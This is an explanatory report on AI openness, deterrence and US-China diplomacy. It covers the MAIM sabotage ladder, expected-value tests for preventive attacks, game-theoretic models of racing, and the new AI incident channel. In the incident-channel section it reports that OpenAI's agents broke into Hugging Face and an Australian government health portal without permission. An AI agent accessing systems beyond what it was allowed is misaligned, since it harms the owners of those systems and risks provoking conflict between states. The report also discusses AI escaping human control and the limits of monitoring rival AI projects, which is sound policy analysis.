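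Two recent graduates had already published their own version in August, working from OpenAI's paper. They estimated the cost at about $50,000. OpenAI had shown that the model was possible and explained how to build it, so withholding the weights delayed imitation by only about six months. The delay still gave researchers some time to study possible misuse.

OpenAI did roughly the opposite with GPT-4 in March 2023. It sold access to the model and published its results on many examinations, but its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing both competition and safety. Rivals could therefore see what the model was able to do, but had to work out for themselves how OpenAI had built it.

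Google's researchers kept publishing, but more slowly. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former employees, reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic and that staff needed more approvals to publish. The delay is long enough for a product to reach the market before competitors can copy the idea behind it. It also means that observers who judge DeepMind by its papers may see its work six months late.

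DeepSeek disclosed more that September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review at a leading scientific journal. The paper put the cost of turning the V3 model into R1 at $294,000, which the well-known $6 million figure for V3 had not included. DeepSeek also told the reviewers that it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although text it had gathered from the web might have contained some.

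Peer review made DeepSeek answer experts' questions about its method, but the reviewers didn't retrain the model or audit the company's spending. The paper also appeared eight months after R1's release. By then investors had sold and bought back their Nvidia shares, and rival labs had studied the model for themselves.

### Whether Chinese labs are becoming more closed

The best-known start-ups have stayed open. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all published the weights of leading models in 2026, and Moonshot did so again with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest companies, have become less open with their best models, which they kept closed.

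The Chinese start-ups have practical reasons to keep releasing their model weights for free. They have too few chips to serve the world from their own data centres, and foreign companies may be more willing to run a Chinese model on their own computers than to send data to China. Free weights also attract programmers and future employees. These reasons would weaken if a start-up took the lead, because it could then charge customers for something they couldn't get elsewhere.

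The Chinese government's draft rules of 16 October would require a licence to export frontier models. A lab could need permission for each major release if officials count posting weights online as an export, but start-ups could carry on much as before if officials count only sales and private transfers. The government hadn't settled the rules by early December, so the draft is evidence that it intends to control openness, but not proof that openness will end.

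The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights, like the one Moonshot planned for Kimi K3, may be an earlier sign of change. If such delays grow from weeks to months, Chinese labs will in practice be more closed, even if they eventually release the weights of every model.

If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, American testers would have to rely on public services, or on intelligence gathering if no such services existed.

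### Four ways to handle a new model

Labs often combine different approaches to openness. DeepSeek published both weights and methods for R1, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and kept its methods secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it, which put it between a closed service and full secrecy.

| Approach | Detection | Belief | Checking | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
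| Open weights | Rivals learn of the model by release day, but not how long the lab has used it | Tests soon settle most doubts about ability; doubts about cost and distillation remain | Anyone with enough hardware can test the model privately and repeatedly | Anyone with the hardware can run and adapt the model at once; building a better one still takes chips and skill |
| Published methods | Rivals learn of the advance when the paper appears, often months after the work | Confidence grows as other labs repeat the result | Another lab has to repeat the work, which can be slow and expensive | Rivals can use the method in their next models |
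| Closed service | Rivals learn of the model at launch | Users can see what the model does, but not its full ability | The provider's filters, prices and rules limit the tests | Rivals know what is possible and may try distillation |
| Full secrecy | Rivals depend on leaks, spies and indirect signs such as missing papers | Rivals can easily dismiss or exaggerate the advance | Outsiders can't test the model without the holder's help | Rivals have to discover the method themselves or steal it |

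## Sabotage, espionage and agreement when a jump looks decisive

An observer that can't copy a rival's new capability may consider attacking before the rival can use it. Both sides would lose something in an attack, so in principle they could agree on terms that both would prefer. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to find such terms. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power create this problem.

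Suppose two countries share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If the observer fights now, it can expect 5 a year after the costs of war, or 50 in total, and the holder can expect 3 a year. A deal that gave the observer 6 a year and the holder 4 would be better for both. But from next year, because of the holder's new AI, the observer could win only 1 a year by fighting, and the holder will have no reason to give it more than that. Even if the holder hands over the whole 10 this year, the observer can expect only 19 from peace (10 now and 1 in each of the next nine years), so it fights.

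If the observer's position weakened by only half a point a year, it could still expect 40.5 from fighting next year. The holder could then keep the peace by giving the observer 9.5 this year and a little less each year after. Such bargains are possible when a lead grows slowly, but may not be when it jumps suddenly.

### When an attack is worth its cost

In practice, the observer isn't sure that the jump has happened or that an attack would work. A simple test is that preventive action pays only if

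*b* × *s* × *L* > *R*

where *b* is the observer's belief that the jump is real and decisive, *s* is the chance that the action works, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *R* is the expected cost of retaliation. The observer pays *R* even if the jump was a false alarm. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | *b* | *s* | *L* | *R* | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
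| One unconfirmed report | 30% | 50% | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| Better evidence | 60% | 50% | 100 | 20 | +10 |
| Better evidence, but a well-protected target | 60% | 25% | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| Better evidence, but the rival can soon rebuild | 60% | 50% | 40 | 20 | −8 |
| Better evidence, but harsher retaliation | 60% | 50% | 100 | 40 | −10 |

The loss is the hardest number to estimate. If the rival can repeat its work in a year, sabotage prevents only a year's loss, unless the observer uses that year to catch up. The observer should also exclude any loss it could prevent more cheaply, such as by improving its defences.

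A leader who thinks that losing the race would destroy the country will set *L* very high. If *L* is 1,000, the chance of success is 50 per cent and the harm from retaliation is 20, an attack passes the test even when the leader is only 4 per cent sure that the jump is real. At that level of confidence, 24 out of 25 such attacks would hit a rival that had made no decisive advance.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, describes three ways to discourage such an attack, which roughly match the terms of the test. The holder can lower *s* by hiding or hardening its data centres, and raise *R* by threatening to retaliate. It can also make waiting more attractive, for example by sharing technology, which lowers *L*. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage and cyberattacks, because the victim may not know who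 did it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for living with this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang urged Trump in a newspaper advertisement to win the AI war. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

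Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would do so whether or not they expected the state to keep control of its AI, because either outcome would threaten their survival. They set out a ladder of actions, from mildest to most severe:

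| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a lab's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing weights |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

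"Superintelligence Strategy" says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, already exists because these projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. No data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. The paper opposes a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the American desert for the same reason. China could see it by satellite and would probably not wait for it to succeed.

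They also want governments to make the stand-off safer by agreeing on what each step of the ladder means, building data centres far from cities and keeping AI chips away from smugglers. Rivals would promise not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

Two parts of this plan conflict. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces. These attacks are easier to hide because training runs often fail on their own. A lab that mistakes sabotage for bad luck may lose some months, but it has no new reason to stop.

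Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr sums up their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no obvious moment to attack. The threat may not stop a state from racing either, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. And since neither side could tell when the other was about to succeed, each would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. The three warn that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

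Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD because it depends on a constant threat to strike first. Under MAD, each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first, which kept the Cold War stand-off fairly stable.

Having to hit hundreds of targets is a good objection to any plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. It is a weaker objection to delaying one training run, which might require reaching only one site. But the rival could then start again elsewhere, and the saboteur would have to keep finding and hitting new targets.

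### Whether a rival can see a jump in time

MAIM works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways they could misjudge this. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had an unbeatable lead.

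Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. One is that governments mostly count chips, computing power and data centres, when better algorithms, model designs or use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek R1, which surprised American officials and was made with fewer resources than American labs used. R1 supports this point, but it gives less support to the idea that a decisive jump could stay hidden, since much of the evidence about R1 was public and it had no lead over OpenAI's o1.

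A lab's AI could also improve itself so quickly, perhaps within days, that a rival's spies would discover it too late for the rival to act. Fear of this could push each side to attack early, since each knows the other is reasoning the same way. This is Arnold's most serious objection, because better monitoring would do little to solve it. MAIM works only if a rival has time to act between the first reliable sign of a jump and its use, and nobody knows how much time there would be.

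The number of labs is another difficulty. At least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote, and some spread their work over several sites. He thinks China has the easier task because American labs have poor security and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. American analysts can at least examine the models that Chinese labs publish.

Finally, the spying itself could make conflict more likely. A spy who enters a lab to measure its progress can also steal its methods, and the lab's government can't easily tell which the spy came for. States might also spread false reports that understate their progress.

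Mazarr notes that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have published a reply to MAIM's critics, but the original strategy already partly answers Arnold. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it needn't depend on spies alone. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine code on site and report only whether the lab was breaking the agreed rules, without revealing its secrets. Arnold objects that such inspectors don't exist and may arrive too late. Human inspectors could start sooner, but they would inevitably learn things the lab wanted to keep from its competitors.

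### Nuclear weapons and leaders' beliefs

Fearon argued in 2025, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI won't remove nuclear deterrence. A country with AGI still couldn't count on a "splendid first strike", which destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. It would have to find and hit every weapon at once, without being able to test the plan first. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its control systems off the internet or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems.

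If Fearon is right, a country with a large lead in AI still couldn't safely invade another nuclear power. That would lower *L* for the United States and China and weaken the case for either attacking the other's labs. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn members of a society against one another.

His argument applies less well to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. It also does not rule out what Hendrycks and his co-authors call "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can overpower others without attacking their nuclear forces, for instance by crippling their power grids. A nuclear state might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a cyberattack, however serious.

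Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike may attack, even if such a strike is impossible. Miles Brundage makes a similar point in the same volume. The Americans built missiles because they wrongly believed in a missile gap. Fearon's technical argument can prevent a war only if leaders have heard it and trust the people making it.

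### How officials might respond, according to RAND's exercises

RAND has tested reactions to such crises in a series of role-playing exercises, Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of them, Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the US president on two developments. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that its own system has reached AGI and asks for government support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND ran the exercise six times.

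Participants had to decide whether to believe both claims, and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. Many recommended helping American labs with investment, access to sensitive government data or looser energy rules. They disagreed most about how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action, even if officials had to skip normal procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

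This fits the expected-value test, because people who disagreed about the loss also disagreed about what to do. The definition of AGI may also have mattered, since participants who defined it differently also disagreed about how much time they had to respond.

The series includes the scenarios Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, with participants playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way to bring some feedback to a policy field that is "still largely speculative".

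Role-play is useful for learning what officials would need to know and where they would disagree, but six runs can't show how likely a president is to order an attack. Participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and the designers decide what goes in the intelligence reports. The Two Moonshots participants also made recommendations only for Washington, so we can learn little from the exercise about how Beijing would interpret the same events.

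### Stealing a rival's AGI

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The paper recommends exercises to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. It also recommends that Washington be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

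Stealing a model wouldn't take it away from China, but it could reduce the American disadvantage and might be less likely to start a war than a missile strike. It would help only if the thieves got the weights or the method in time and the United States had enough chips to run the resulting model, which it probably would. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project saved Moscow a year or two, which suggests that theft can help. A year would be a large gain in AI, where rivals are usually months apart.

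Stealing weights has risks too. China might take the break-in for the start of sabotage, since Hendrycks and his co-authors put theft on the same step of the ladder as spoiling a training run. Theft would also be awkward for Washington, which has accused Moonshot of something milder, distilling Anthropic's model.

Another reason not to rush into an attack, according to CNAS, is that AGI wouldn't automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn it into economic growth, weapons or influence, and the AI would have to do useful work more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also warns that the four phases might blur together if nobody can observe exactly when AGI arrives. A president who planned to strike as soon as China reached AGI might never know that it had.

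### When both countries gain by going slower

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to examine when two countries could agree to be careful. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the greater risk of disaster.

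A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning and loses *c*. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, it gains 16. The result then depends on whether *c* is above or below 16:

| Cost of the added risk (*c*) | Both careful | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 for the faster, 34 for the careful | 50 each |
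| 30 | 60 each | 46 for the faster, 14 for the careful | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful, which is the prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful has no reason to break the agreement. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will do the same, because 30 is better than 14. Fear of disaster therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, because each country also needs good reason to believe that the other is keeping to the agreement.

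Abraham and her co-authors then let the countries choose again and again until one of them reaches AGI. Let *p* be the chance that nobody gets there in a given round. If each country sticks to one pace, careful development is stable when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

where *C* is what a country earns from ordinary AI in a round when both are careful, and *F* is what it earns if it accelerates alone. With *c* at 10 and the other numbers as before, the part in square brackets is 6. If *p* is 90 per cent, being careful has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If *p* is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. In the prisoner's dilemma, then, an agreement gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

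That condition may be hard to meet, since a lab that accelerates will often have better products to sell. Countries can also keep each other careful by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This works only if they notice the cheating, so they still face the problem of observing a rival's progress.

In the model, governments control the pace of their labs and see the same risks and rewards. In practice, American labs have mostly set their own pace, and in the 2024 talks between the two governments, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry. The quick imitation that American labs complain about could also make a race less tempting, because the country that comes second may be able to copy the winner cheaply. If that raised *B* from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, less than a *c* of 10, and cooperation would become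 possible.

The prospects for agreement are worse when sabotage is possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a related model in which the United States and China grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. The two models differ on whether repeated play helps, but in both, a danger that both countries take seriously makes agreement more likely.

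An AI treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear treaties were. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would need access to both military and business secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. This would identify military systems, but a civilian lab could still make a decisive jump.

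### Preparing to survive a rival's advantage

A country can also make itself less vulnerable without its rival's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the idea from the Cold War, when weapons that could "ride out" a first strike made it less tempting to launch one. Their strategy, which isn't meant to win the AI race or slow it down, is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

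Under the expected-value test, better protection for American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. Better defences against Chinese AI would reduce the loss Washington fears, and so its reason to strike first.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would each formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its hospitals, power grids and other services to cope with AI-enabled attacks. He admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

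Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. The AI advances of 2026 support the assumption of unevenness, since a lab could be far ahead in hacking without leading by as much elsewhere. They give less support to the assumption of gradual progress, because Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 went well beyond the earlier trend in hacking within weeks of each other. Resilience can protect a country against a lead of several months, but not against a decisive capability, which by definition rivals can't offset in time.

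### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. Their follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. American officials wanted to discuss AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "being a trap". In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

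The second Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about the model in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. This is some of the best evidence that a capability jump can lead rivals to talk, as well as to race or threaten each other. It fits the RAND model, in which greater fear of a shared disaster makes cooperation easier.

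Progress was slow after that. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese text used "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

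Neither statement defined an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could help prevent retaliation.

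Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. The White House's October demand that American companies report security incidents was a step towards this. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The channel could therefore reduce the danger of a false alarm, but it does little about a real jump. A lab that made a decisive advance without an accident would have nothing to report. Even if its government did call, it couldn't prove that it wouldn't use the advance later, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

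The dialogue might help more with that problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If each side understood how the other tested its models, it could better judge the other's claims. But sharing a test method falls well short of letting a rival run the test. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

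Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese news agency's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports, Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise.

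EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the same summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China's official account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules that same week.

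Since then, neither government seems to have said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer a call. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
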